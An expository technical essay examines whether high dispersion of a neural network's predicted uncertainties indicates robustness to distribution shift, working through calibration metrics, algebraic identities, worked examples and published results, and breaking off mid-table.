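# Does Greater Dispersion in a Neural Network's Uncertainty Estimates Signal Robustness to Distribution Shift?

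## The claim and the background needed to judge it

For each input, some neural networks give both a prediction and an estimate of how far off that prediction is likely to be. This estimate, the predicted uncertainty (σ), is a standard deviation, so a small σ means that the true value should lie close to the prediction. Dispersion is how much the σ values vary across a dataset. Its usual measure is the coefficient of variation (Cv), the standard deviation of the σ values divided by their mean. A model that gives every input the same σ has zero dispersion, however large that σ is.

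Researchers who compare methods for producing σ often count high dispersion in a method's favour. It is easy to infer from this that a model with high dispersion will also be more robust when its inputs stop resembling its training data. Whether that follows depends a good deal on where σ comes from and what "robust" means.

### Where σ comes from

Scalia, Grambow and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction*, trained networks to predict the formation enthalpy of small organic molecules, roughly the energy absorbed or released when a molecule forms from its elements. Their data contained calculated enthalpies for 131,722 molecules. Their basic network takes a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds and returns a single predicted enthalpy in kilocalories per mole, without an uncertainty estimate σ.

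The simplest way to get a σ is to add a second output to the network's last layer, so that it returns a variance σ² next to the predicted value μ. Nobody has to supply correct σ values for training, because the loss function (the quantity that training tries to make small) does the work. For a molecule whose true enthalpy is y, the loss is

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 .$$

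A larger σ shrinks the first term, which reduces the penalty for a large error, but it increases the second term. For a given error, the sum is smallest when σ equals the size of that error, so training pushes σ towards the typical error on similar molecules. This method is called mean-variance estimation. It mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and cannot account for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge, for instance when the training set contained few molecules of some kind.

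Deep ensembles go after the epistemic part. Scalia and colleagues trained the same network fifteen times from different random starting weights, took the average of the fifteen answers as the prediction, and used the variance of the answers as the epistemic uncertainty. The idea is that training forces all fifteen networks to fit the training molecules, so they should agree on molecules of that kind, while nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. If each network also has a variance output of its own, the two parts add up:

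$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \text{average of the networks' variances} + \text{variance of the networks' predictions}.$$

Training many networks is expensive, and Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper imitation. Dropout means switching off a random selection of a network's units during training, a standard guard against overfitting. The Monte Carlo version leaves it on afterwards. Scalia and colleagues passed each molecule through one network 150 times, with different units off each time, and the spread of the 150 answers stood in for the disagreement of an ensemble. One drawback they point out is that the dropout rate helps determine how large the epistemic uncertainty comes out, and the rate is a setting of the method, not a fact about the molecule. (They used a variant that tunes it automatically.)

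Evidential regression needs only one network and one pass. The network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which together describe a whole distribution of possible means and variances for the molecule. Dai, Adhikari and Wen (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, give the formulas in their review of such methods for chemistry and materials science. The prediction is γ, and the variance is

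$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}+\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)},$$

where the first term is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. The second term is just the first divided by ν. So where an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty by an actual disagreement between networks, evidential regression relies on a number that the network has learned to output.

### Distribution shift and the two meanings of robustness

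Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark of real cases. In its weather task, the training data came from tropical, dry and mild temperate climates between September 2018 and early April 2019, and the shifted test data came from snowy and polar climates between May and July 2019. An ensemble of decision-tree models had a root-mean-square temperature error of 1.52 °C on new data from the training climates and seasons, and 2.37 °C on the shifted data.

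Scalia and colleagues created an artificial shift by grouping molecules by scaffold, the core structure on which a molecule is built, and keeping each group entirely in or entirely out of the training set. Under a random split, the network without a σ had a mean absolute error of 1.04 kcal/mol, and the ensemble had 0.74. Under the scaffold split, the errors rose to 1.77 and 1.21.

One meaning of robustness is accuracy robustness, or how little a model's prediction errors grow under shift. The gap between two models can depend on whether that growth is measured in absolute or proportional terms. The ensemble's error grew by 0.47 kcal/mol and the single network's by 0.73, but the proportional increases were similar, at 64% and 70%.

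Uncertainty robustness, as distinct from the robustness of the predictions, is how well the σ values stay calibrated under shift (that is, match the actual errors) and keep ranking the errors, with larger σ on worse predictions. *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (2021) examines the two kinds of robustness separately, first for the predictions and then for the σ values. On images with unfamiliar distortions, the σ of a standard deep ensemble at first rose with the error, then stopped rising at about 0.15 while the error kept growing.

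A model can have either of the two properties without the other. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested methods on increasingly corrupted photographs. Classification accuracy fell below 25%, yet for all but one of the methods the uncertainties separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in a task where the model labels every pixel of an image. Under heavy noise and blur, the score for overlap with the correct regions fell from 0.764 to 0.186, while the score for how well uncertainty picks out wrong pixels, where 0.5 is chance, fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. Abstention, here passing the most uncertain pixels to someone else, cut errors by 45.6% on clean images but only 25.0% on the degraded ones, because the model had mislabeled most of their pixels.

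Conversely, a model can have good calibration scores on shifted data even when its errors are large. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) created a shift in the California dataset by excluding records with extreme values of two input features from training, then testing on those records. A single network's error rose from about 0.1 to 0.54, while a deep ensemble's rose only to about 0.18. Yet the single network had the best calibration scores of all the models on the shifted data. Those scores measure average calibration over the whole test set, so they do not show that each σ was right. Even so, choosing a model by these scores would have meant picking one with about three times the ensemble's error.

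Malinin and colleagues regard the two properties as equally important. They argue that a model should be robust and, where it is not, should give a high uncertainty so that, for example, a person can take over the steering wheel. Their preferred score combines both by tracking the average error as correct answers replace the model's predictions, starting with the most uncertain. A model can improve its score by making smaller errors or by assigning its large σ values to its worst predictions, and the score alone does not show which happened. A combined score is reasonable for judging a whole system, but it makes it easy to confuse the two meanings of robustness.

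### Why anyone wanted high dispersion

The preference for a high Cv comes from a weakness in a calibration test. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, proposed testing calibration at each level of σ by sorting the predictions by σ, dividing them into bins, and comparing the typical σ in each bin with the typical error there. They noticed that a model that assigns the same σ to every input passes this test perfectly if that σ matches its overall error, even though its σ is useless for telling good predictions from bad ones. So they added Cv, which is zero for such a model, and wrote that ideally it should be high. They treated it as a "secondary diagnostic tool" behind the calibration error.

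That argument does not address distribution shift. It is also only an argument against a Cv of zero, and does not show that a Cv of 0.8 is better than one of 0.4.

Later authors have mostly repeated the reason or made it more practical. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) treats a high Cv as a sign that σ depends strongly on the input, and a Cv of zero as a sign that σ is uninformative. In *Clarifying Trust of Materials Property Predictions using Neural Networks* (2023), Gruich, Madhavan and colleagues compared methods for screening catalysts. They call high dispersion desirable because it lets a user set rules, such as putting very uncertain materials aside for further study. They tested only on data of the same kind as the training data, and they say that performance in other, more complex material spaces is unclear. Dai and colleagues also prefer a higher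 Cv, so that a user can tell data points apart by their uncertainty, but they rank it below calibration because dispersion doesn't measure how the σ values relate to the errors.

Dai and colleagues connect uncertainty with robustness at one point, in a remark on active learning, where researchers use σ to decide which new examples to collect and then retrain the model on them. Uncertainty can help there, but the robustness comes from the new training data, and a model with a high Cv gets no such benefit without retraining.

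Other authors are warier of Cv. Scalia and colleagues, who adopted it soon after Levi and colleagues proposed it, warn that a higher value does not necessarily mean more accurate uncertainties, and that the right amount of dispersion depends on the dataset and may be low. They used Cv to check that a method had not improved its calibration by making its σ values more alike. They describe performance under domain shift (their term for distribution shift) as "orthogonal" to the other measures, including Cv, and therefore as something to test separately. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of tabular data, adds that if the true errors are about the same size everywhere, high dispersion is spurious variation.

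The claim has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form, which is roughly the published position, is that between models of comparable calibration, the one with higher dispersion is more useful because its σ values distinguish between inputs. The strong form is that high dispersion is a sign of robustness when inputs shift after deployment. No published work seems to assert the strong form outright, though the literature is large and such a work may exist. The strong form is best treated as an inference that a reader could easily draw from the weak form, and the question is whether that inference is sound.

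"Dispersion" has several other meanings in related work, which makes the inference from dispersion to robustness easier to draw. In *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025), it is the width of a single prediction's distribution, which adapts to the input and is meant to respond to shift. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026), it is the disagreement among the members of an ensemble. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025), it is the spread of a language model's internal representations, and larger values are associated with more correct answers on unfamiliar datasets. Cv instead measures how σ varies from input to input, so results about these other quantities are not results about Cv.

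### The inference in four premises

There is a line of thought that makes the strong form plausible, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) states the central intuition: far from the training data the relationship that a model has learned may no longer hold, so its uncertainty ought to go up. A model whose σ values vary a great deal looks like a model that can do this. It already treats some inputs as harder than others, and one might expect it to treat strange inputs as harder still. Spelled out, the inference needs four premises:

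1. Differences in σ mark differences in error. Where the model gives a larger σ, its predictions really are worse.
2. σ rises on shifted inputs.
3. σ stays dependable on those inputs: it rises by about the right amount, and it still ranks the errors.
4. A model with dependable σ is more robust.

The following sections test the premises in this order. The strong form of the claim compares models, so the first three premises must hold to a greater degree for models with higher dispersion, not just for neural networks in general. Otherwise, Cv would not help in choosing between models.

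How much the last premise must establish depends on whether the conclusion is about uncertainty robustness or accuracy robustness. Uncertainty robustness means having dependable σ under shift, so in that case the premise is true almost by definition, and the difficulty lies in the other three premises. For accuracy robustness, the premise must link the quality of a model's uncertainties to the size of its errors. The single network that Blørstad and colleagues tested on California already counts against that link, because it had the best calibration scores but three times the ensemble's error.

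## How dispersion, sharpness and calibration constrain one another

All four premises concern errors or robustness, but the formula for Cv does not include prediction errors. Only calibration can connect Cv to those errors, and some short algebra shows how strong that connection can be.

### Measures of σ alone

Take a test set of N inputs with predicted uncertainties σ₁ to σ_N, and write σ̄ for their mean. Then

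$$C_v=\frac{1}{\bar\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2}.$$

Levi and colleagues divide by N − 1, but dividing by N keeps the algebra below exact, and the difference is negligible on a large test set. For example, if half the σ values are 1 and half are 3, their mean is 2, their standard deviation is 1, and Cv is 0.5.

Some researchers also report the interquartile range,

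$$\text{IQR}=Q_3-Q_1,$$

where a quarter of the σ values lie below Q₁ and three quarters lie below Q₃. It has the units of the prediction and ignores the extremes, whereas Cv has no units and a few huge values can dominate it. The two can disagree about which method is the most dispersed. When Gruich and colleagues predicted how strongly molecules bind to catalyst surfaces, Monte Carlo dropout had the widest interquartile range. By Cv, evidential regression was far ahead with 2.13, against 0.79 for an ensemble and 0.78 for dropout. Evidential regression had given some outliers enormous σ values, which inflate Cv and hardly touch the interquartile range. So a very high Cv may describe a small tail of the test set and not the bulk of it.

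*ScoringBench* uses "dispersion" to mean the standard deviation of σ, without dividing by the mean. Doubling every σ therefore doubles this dispersion but leaves Cv unchanged.

Sharpness is the root mean square of σ,

$$S=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2},$$

and a smaller S is sharper. Taken alone it is a poor guide, since a model can improve it just by shrinking every σ. The ensemble that Gruich and colleagues tested was the sharpest of their three methods, at 0.168 electronvolts (eV). But the underlying network had a mean absolute error of 0.651 eV, and its accuracy was much the same under all three methods, so the ensemble was sharp mainly because it was badly overconfident. *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) accordingly limits fair comparisons of sharpness to well-calibrated models. The same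 priority appears in the older statistics of forecasting, where Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed to maximize sharpness subject to calibration.

### Measures that compare σ with the errors

"Calibration" has several definitions, and a model can satisfy one and fail another. The loosest is average calibration. Writing eᵢ for the error on input i, it requires

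$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^2\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2 .$$

Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that this comparison ignores which error belongs to which σ. Shuffling the σ values among the inputs leaves both sides unchanged. He prefers to divide each error by its own σ, square the result, and check whether the average is 1. This test is stricter, but σ values that are too small on some inputs can still offset values that are too large on others.

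Interval-based calibration comes from Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*. It applies to models that output a whole probability distribution for each input, such as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let Fᵢ(y) be the probability that the model gives to a true value of y or less. The model is calibrated if, on a large enough dataset,

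$$\frac{\text{number of inputs with } y_i\le F_i^{-1}(p)}{N}\;\to\; p\qquad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a model is calibrated, a tenth of the true values fall below the tenth percentile it predicted for them, half fall below the predicted median, and so on. A calibration curve plots the observed shares against the expected ones. The area between the curve and the diagonal, called the miscalibration area, is a common score.

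Levi and colleagues wanted something more local. Their definition requires that, among all the inputs to which a model gives a particular σ, the mean squared error equals σ²:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\mu)^2\mid\sigma\right]=\sigma^2\qquad\text{for every }\sigma .$$

In practice they check this in M equal-sized bins of inputs with similar σ. For bin j they compute the root mean variance, RMV(j), which is the root mean square of the σ values in it, and the root-mean-square error, RMSE(j). The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is the average relative gap:

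$$\text{ENCE}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{|\text{RMV}(j)-\text{RMSE}(j)|}{\text{RMV}(j)} .$$

A constant σ can pass this test no matter how much the individual errors differ. Because σ takes only one value, the test requires only average calibration.

A milder form of the same problem affects models whose σ varies. Pernot distinguishes calibration at each level of σ (consistency) from calibration for each kind of input (adaptivity). He found that one model's predictions of the energies of 13,885 molecules were well calibrated on average (the mean squared ratio of error to σ was 0.96) and fairly well calibrated at most levels of σ. But when he sorted the molecules by mass, σ appeared too large for the lighter molecules and slightly too small for the heavier ones. Calibration that depends on these errors offsetting each other can fail under shift, because a new dataset may contain more heavy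 molecules than light ones.

ENCE can also be positive when the true calibration error is zero. In a separate note, *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (2023), Pernot simulated 5,000 errors with a constant, correct σ and got an ENCE of about 5% with 36 bins. The error in a small bin fluctuates by chance, and deviations in either direction increase the score. For well-calibrated data, ENCE grows with the square root of the number of bins, so comparing models requires identical binning. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a comparison of methods for analyzing optical pulse signals, used 15 bins throughout for this reason.

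### What accuracy leaves for dispersion to describe

The variance of any set of numbers is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. For the σ values this gives

$$\text{variance of }\sigma=\text{mean}(\sigma^2)-\bar\sigma^2 .$$

By definition, Cv² is the left-hand side divided by σ̄². Rearranging,

$$\text{mean}(\sigma^2)=\bar\sigma^2\,(1+C_v^2),\qquad\text{and so}\qquad S=\bar\sigma\sqrt{1+C_v^2}.$$

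Suppose the model is calibrated on average, so that mean σ² equals the mean squared error. Then the sharpness S equals the root-mean-square error, and the model can become sharper only by making smaller errors. Cv then describes how a fixed total variance is distributed among the inputs. Average calibration holds whether that variance is spread equally or concentrated almost entirely on a few inputs, and whether or not the inputs with the largest variances have the largest errors.

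This limits the strong form of the claim. A model with any given error can have any Cv and still be calibrated on average, so knowing that a model is calibrated on average doesn't let us infer the size of its errors from its Cv, before or after a shift.

The identity has a side effect on benchmarks. At a fixed root-mean-square error, the mean of σ is

$$\bar\sigma=\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1+C_v^2}},$$

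which falls as Cv rises. *ScoringBench* measures sharpness by this mean and not by the root mean square. Of two equally accurate models, both calibrated on average, it will therefore rate the more dispersed one as sharper. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) recommends choosing, at a given level of calibration, the model with narrower prediction intervals and larger Cv. For normal distributions the width of an interval is proportional to σ. So when two models also have equal errors and are calibrated on average, the recommendation counts a single preference twice.

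Dai and colleagues describe a benchmark in which several methods had about the same mean absolute error, 0.20 eV, and about the same miscalibration area. Monte Carlo dropout was sharper than an ensemble (0.09 against 0.14) but less dispersed (a Cv of 0.82 against 1.06). Both were overconfident. A root-mean-square error is never smaller than the mean absolute error, so to be calibrated on average, each method needed a sharpness value of at least about 0.20. Dropout's apparent advantage in sharpness therefore looks like greater overconfidence, although Dai and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that a method can do well on one metric and badly on another.

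### Rescaling changes calibration and leaves Cv alone

Multiplying every σ by a constant c multiplies both their mean and their standard deviation by c, so the ratio between them, Cv, does not change. Sharpness is also multiplied by c, and mean σ² is multiplied by c², which can make a badly calibrated model well calibrated or the reverse.

Levi and colleagues provide a demonstration with a network that draws boxes around objects in road scenes and gives a σ for each box's position, width and height. The σ values were too small, and multiplying them by factors between 1.1 and 1.2 reduced ENCE on all four outputs:

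| Output | ENCE before | ENCE after | Cv before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 16.5% | 8.3% | 0.40 |
| Vertical position | 25.4% | 4.7% | 0.33 |
| Width | 24.4% | 8.4% | 0.38 |
| Height | 12.6% | 5.7% | 0.26 |

They also applied the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues, which reshapes each predicted distribution so that the intervals contain the right share of true values. Cv again did not change, because when the predicted distributions are normal, the method changes each one in the same way relative to its own σ and so multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor.

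This matters for the strong form because a shift may double all of a model's errors. The right response is then to double every σ, which leaves Cv unchanged.

Adding a constant to every σ does change Cv. If the σ values 1 and 3 become 3 and 5, their standard deviation is still 1 but their mean rises from 2 to 4, so Cv falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Weather forecasters met this problem long before Levi and colleagues proposed Cv for neural networks. Jewson (2004), in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature*, studied ensembles of weather simulations, whose spread serves as a σ. Calibrating that spread required both multiplying it and adding a constant. He and his colleagues had introduced the same ratio in 2003 as the "coefficient of variation of spread", and he insisted on calculating it only after calibration. He also interpreted it more cautiously than later authors. He took a small value to mean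 that forecasters might as well treat the uncertainty as constant, but he did not infer from a large value that the spread was right.

### A worked example

The loss from mean-variance estimation can put these points into numbers. It is the Gaussian log loss without its constant term, and a lower value is better. For inputs whose errors have a true spread (standard deviation) of τ, its expected value is

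$$\frac{\tau^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma .$$

Suppose half the inputs have errors with spread 1 and half have errors with spread 3. The mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Consider three models that make identical predictions and differ only in σ.

A model with a constant σ of √5 has a loss of 5/10 + log √5 = 1.30. If a model gives every input its correct σ, the first term of the loss is ½ everywhere, and the loss is ½ + ½ log 3 = 1.05. The last model uses the same σ values, 1 and 3, but assigns them to inputs at random. The average of 1/σ² is 5/9, so its loss is ½ × 5 × 5/9 + ½ log 3 = 1.94.

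| σ | Mean σ² | Cv | ENCE | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, √5 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 1.30 |
| Correct, 1 or 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1.05 |
| Random, 1 or 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 75% | 1.94 |

All three models are calibrated on average and equally sharp. Two have the same Cv, but one is better than the constant model and the other is much worse. Multiplying the random σ values by the best possible factor, 5/3, lowers their loss to 1.56, which is still worse than the constant model's.

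The comparison between the constant and the correct σ is the best case for valuing dispersion. If a model is calibrated at each level of σ, its advantage in log loss over a constant σ is

$$\tfrac12\log\text{mean}(\sigma^2)-\text{mean}(\log\sigma),$$

which is never negative and is roughly Cv² when Cv is small. In the example it is 0.255, and Cv² is 0.25. So the weak form of the claim is sound when "comparable calibration" means calibration at each level of σ and the models are equally accurate. Under those conditions, more dispersion generally does mean a better description of the errors. Jewson's preferred test was to measure this gain directly, as the improvement in log-likelihood from letting the spread vary. For the temperature forecasts that he examined, the gain was small.

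Suppose a shift doubles all the errors, to spreads of 2 and 6. The table compares four models that all had the correct σ on the old inputs, so before the shift they all had a Cv of 0.5 and a loss of 1.05. They differ in the σ values they predict on the shifted inputs. The last column shows Cv on a test set that is half old inputs and half shifted ones.

| σ on shifted inputs | Loss on shifted inputs | Cv on shifted inputs | Cv on the mixed set |
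|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: 1 or 3 | 2.55 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Doubled: 2 or 6 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Halved: 0.5 or 1.5 | 7.86 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| The same for all: √20 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.44 |

The model that doubles its σ has matched the increase in its errors exactly, while the one that keeps its old σ is now badly overconfident. Yet both have a Cv of 0.5 on the old inputs and on the shifted ones. No measurement on the old data would tell them apart. Their accuracy robustness is also the same, because all four models make the same predictions and all their errors double.

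The mixed test set partly supports the claim. On it, the responsive model's σ values are 1, 3, 2 and 6 in equal numbers, and its Cv rises to 0.62, while the unresponsive model's Cv stays at 0.50. If a test set already contains shifted inputs, a high Cv can reflect a model's response to them.

Even then, it is a weak sign. A model that halves its σ on the shifted inputs, becoming more confident as its errors double, has the same Cv of 0.62. Taken together, its σ values are half the responsive model's, and Cv doesn't depend on scale. The model that gives every shifted input a σ of √20 has the right average level of uncertainty and a better loss than the unresponsive model, but the lowest Cv of the four. Anyone who knows which inputs are shifted can learn more by comparing the mean σ on the shifted and unshifted halves, which doesn't require the true values either.

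The claim is partly right when a shift changes the mix of inputs but not the errors on each kind of input, because varied uncertainties can then protect calibration. Suppose the harder inputs, with spread 3, go from half of the data to four fifths, raising the mean squared error from 5 to 7.4. The model with correct σ values stays calibrated without adjustment, since it still gives the harder inputs a σ of 3. The constant model, with a σ² of 5, becomes overconfident. The protection comes from the match between σ and error, not from the amount of variation. The model with random σ values also has a mean σ² of 5 on the new mix, and is just as overconfident on average as the constant one. The correct model's Cv even falls from 0.5 to 0.31, because more of its inputs are now alike. As Scalia and colleagues warned, the right amount of dispersion depends on the dataset.

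### Random uncertainties that pass a calibration test

In the worked example, ENCE detects the random σ values. Levi and colleagues proved with a short construction that interval-based calibration can miss such values entirely.

Let the true values y follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each input, the network draws a number z from the same distribution, independently of y and the input, and predicts a Cauchy distribution centered on 0 with scale γ = |z|, so the width of the prediction is pure noise. A Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. It has no standard deviation, so γ takes the place of σ.

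We can check calibration by dividing each true value by its predicted scale. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, and because that distribution is symmetric, y/|z| follows it too. If every prediction were right, y/γ would have this same distribution. The true value therefore falls below the predicted p-th quantile with probability p, for every p, so the network is perfectly calibrated by the interval-based definition.

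The construction also shows that Cv adds little as a safeguard. The scales |z| have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, which gives a Cv of 0.76, about twice the values in the road-scene experiment. A benchmark that scored models on interval-based calibration and Cv would rate this network as perfectly calibrated and highly dispersed, even though its uncertainties contain no information.

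Levi and colleagues note that a version with normal predictions also exists, although it has no simple formula, so the problem does not depend on the heavy tails of the Cauchy distribution. It arises because averaging over the whole dataset lets intervals that are too narrow on some inputs offset intervals that are too wide on others. Levi and colleagues also confirmed this in experiments with random uncertainties.

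### Calibration metrics that contradict one another

The weak form of the claim compares models with similar calibration, so researchers must be able to tell when calibration is similar. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*. They trained deep ensembles on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, scored the results with ten metrics from the literature plus a few reference measures, and checked whether the metrics ranked the datasets similarly.

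On the real data, the metrics fell into two groups. In the first, log loss and other scores that rate a whole predicted distribution or interval agreed with one another and with sharpness and root-mean-square error. The second contained interval-based calibration error, ENCE and two similar metrics, though ENCE fitted less closely. Correlations between the groups ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative. On one dataset, the ensemble scored as highly reliable on the first group of metrics but worst of all on the second.

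Some of this disagreement is unsurprising. If a model is calibrated on average, its sharpness equals its root-mean-square error, and log loss also rises with the size of the errors. These metrics will therefore tend to rank datasets by how hard they are to predict rather than by calibration. In a more telling test, Wibbeke and colleagues compared the same model's scores before and after recalibration, applying four methods to the real datasets and counting changes of more than 3%. For nearly every combination of method and dataset, at least one metric improved and another worsened. A researcher could thus make a recalibration look successful by choosing the metric.

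Nobody can tell which metric is right in such a case without knowing the true uncertainty, so they also simulated predictions with correct σ values and then introduced controlled errors. When they multiplied every σ by 0.9, log loss mostly failed to detect the error. The worked example suggests why, since the same change raises the loss only from 1.05 to 1.06, or about 1%, but raises ENCE from 0 to 11%. When they distorted both the predictions and the σ values by amounts that varied across the inputs, the group of metrics around interval-based calibration wrongly showed an improvement on about half the datasets. ENCE was an exception and usually detected the errors, as did a score that combines the width of the prediction intervals with the share of true values inside them. They recommend ENCE, on test sets of at least 500 to 1,000 inputs.

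That advice is not universal. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, compared four metrics, not including ENCE, and found interval-based calibration error the most stable and the easiest to interpret. Stability is useful in a metric, but the Cauchy construction shows that worthless uncertainties can still get a perfect score on a stable one.

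Their own results also show that a model can have a low calibration error and still be wildly overconfident on inputs it has never seen. On one synthetic dataset, where the true values split into two branches that a single normal distribution cannot represent, a deep ensemble had a calibration error of 0.0229 and a log loss of 0.81. On another, where the training data had a gap that the test data did not, the calibration error was lower, at 0.0145, but the log loss was 36.4, which means that some errors were enormous relative to their σ. Matching models on calibration error before comparing their Cv would not have screened out the ensemble trained on the second dataset.

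## Whether varied uncertainties are informative uncertainties

The first premise is that differences in σ indicate differences in error. The Cauchy construction proves that this premise can fail completely. Experiments are needed to determine whether it fails in trained models, and whether a high Cv is a sign that it holds.

### What variation makes possible

Errors are heteroscedastic when their typical size differs from input to input. A model must then vary σ across inputs to describe its errors correctly.

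In practice, informative uncertainties let a model abstain when its prediction is likely to be wrong. Scalia and colleagues measured this benefit by discarding molecules in order of σ, largest first, and tracking the mean absolute error on the rest. On test molecules similar to the training set, the ensemble's error fell from 0.74 kcal/mol on all molecules to 0.19 on the 5% with the smallest σ. Discarding molecules at random would have left the error about the same.

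Even a perfectly correct σ ranks individual errors only loosely, because an input with a large σ can still have a small error. Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (*Uncertain of uncertainties?*, 2023) drew simulated errors from normal distributions with known σ. The rank correlation between σ and error size, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, was 0.55 over a wide range of σ. It fell to 0.31 when σ ran from 0.5 to 1.5, a range they consider more realistic for chemical data.

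A short formula explains the difference. Take two predictions with correct uncertainties σ₁ < σ₂ and independent normal errors. The chance that the prediction with the smaller σ nevertheless has the larger error is

$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}.$$

Suppose two predictions have independent, zero-mean Gaussian errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, where σ₁ is smaller. The probability that the first prediction has the larger absolute error is 47% if σ₂ is a tenth larger than σ₁, 20% if it is three times as large, and 6% if it is ten times as large. When the σ values are close together, sorting predictions by σ is not much better than guessing which has the larger error.

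This is a better argument for dispersion than the one against a constant σ, because it favours a Cv of 0.8 over 0.4, not just over zero. But it assumes that both sets of σ values are correct.

### Variation that exaggerates the differences

High dispersion is spurious unless the errors are heteroscedastic, so *ScoringBench* includes it only as a secondary diagnostic, not something to optimize. Even with heteroscedastic errors, dispersion is informative only if the larger σ values fall on inputs where errors tend to be larger, and are larger by about the right amount.

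The log loss shows how much this matters. For an input whose errors have spread τ, the expected loss is lowest at σ = τ and rises by about ((σ − τ)/τ)² for small misses. Now suppose σ is right on average and varies only moderately. Let b be the slope of the typical error against σ, so that b = 1 if the error rises one for one with σ, and b = 0 if the two are unrelated. Averaging the squared misses gives the improvement over a constant σ:

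$$\text{gain}\approx(2b-1)\,C_v^2 .$$

A correct σ gains about Cv², and a σ unrelated to the errors loses about the same amount. Variation is worth having only if b is above one half. Cv determines how large the gain or loss is, but b determines which of the two it is, and Cv contains no information about b. (The approximation flatters a bad σ when variation is large: in the two-group example, with a Cv of 0.5, the random σ lost more than the correct one gained.)

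Rasmussen and colleagues measured this slope for random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, rather than for neural networks. They trained nine forests, on 100 to 150,000 molecules each, to predict logP, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water. They used the standard deviation of the trees' predictions as σ. On 5,000 test molecules, average calibration was good, with miscalibration areas between 0.00 and 0.05. They then binned the molecules by σ and fitted a line to each bin's root-mean-square error against its typical σ. A well-calibrated σ would give a slope of 1, but the nine slopes were between 0.55 and 0.69.

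These σ values were informative, since larger ones went with larger errors. But they exaggerated the differences, and by the formula above they achieved only a tenth to two fifths of the gain implied by their Cv. The rank correlations, at 0.10 to 0.14, were also lower than the 0.18 to 0.21 that correct σ values with the same spread would have given.

For these forests, a lower Cv would have been better. With 1,000 training molecules, the fitted line was 0.55σ + 0.45. Replacing each σ with the value on that line would bring the uncertainties closer to the errors. It would also cut Cv by nearly half, because σ averaged about 1.

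The miscalibration area did not reflect this exaggeration because opposite mistakes cancelled out. When Rasmussen and colleagues simulated a similar case, the area was 0.07 for each half of the data but close to zero for the whole set.

### High dispersion with poor ranking

Scalia and colleagues warned that a higher Cv does not necessarily mean better uncertainties, that the right Cv depends on the dataset, and that Cv does not reflect how large the σ values are.

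Their results on molecules similar to the training set include a case where the highest Cv came with the worst ranking and σ values that were far too small. Besides dropout and an ordinary ensemble, they tested bootstrapping, in which each network in the ensemble trains on its own random resample of the data. They scored the epistemic, aleatoric and total σ separately for each method. To compute the ranking gap in the table, they discarded molecules by σ and, separately, by actual error, then summed the differences in the remaining error at each percentile. A smaller gap is better. The error drop is the error on all molecules divided by the error on the most confident percentile, so a larger drop is better.

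| σ | Cv | Ranking gap | Error drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, epistemic | 0.97 | 46.7 | 1.67 |
| Ensemble, epistemic | 0.74 | 18.8 | 6.72 |
| Bootstrapping, epistemic | 0.74 | 19.2 | 6.85 |
| Bootstrapping, total | 0.71 | 19.1 | 6.85 |
| Ensemble, total | 0.67 | 17.0 | 7.40 |
| Ensemble, aleatoric | 0.51 | 20.8 | 4.93 |
| Dropout, aleatoric | 0.50 | 31.6 | 2.55 |
| Dropout, total | 0.49 | 31.7 | 2.62 |
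| Bootstrapping, aleatoric | 0.45 | 25.1 | 5.23 |

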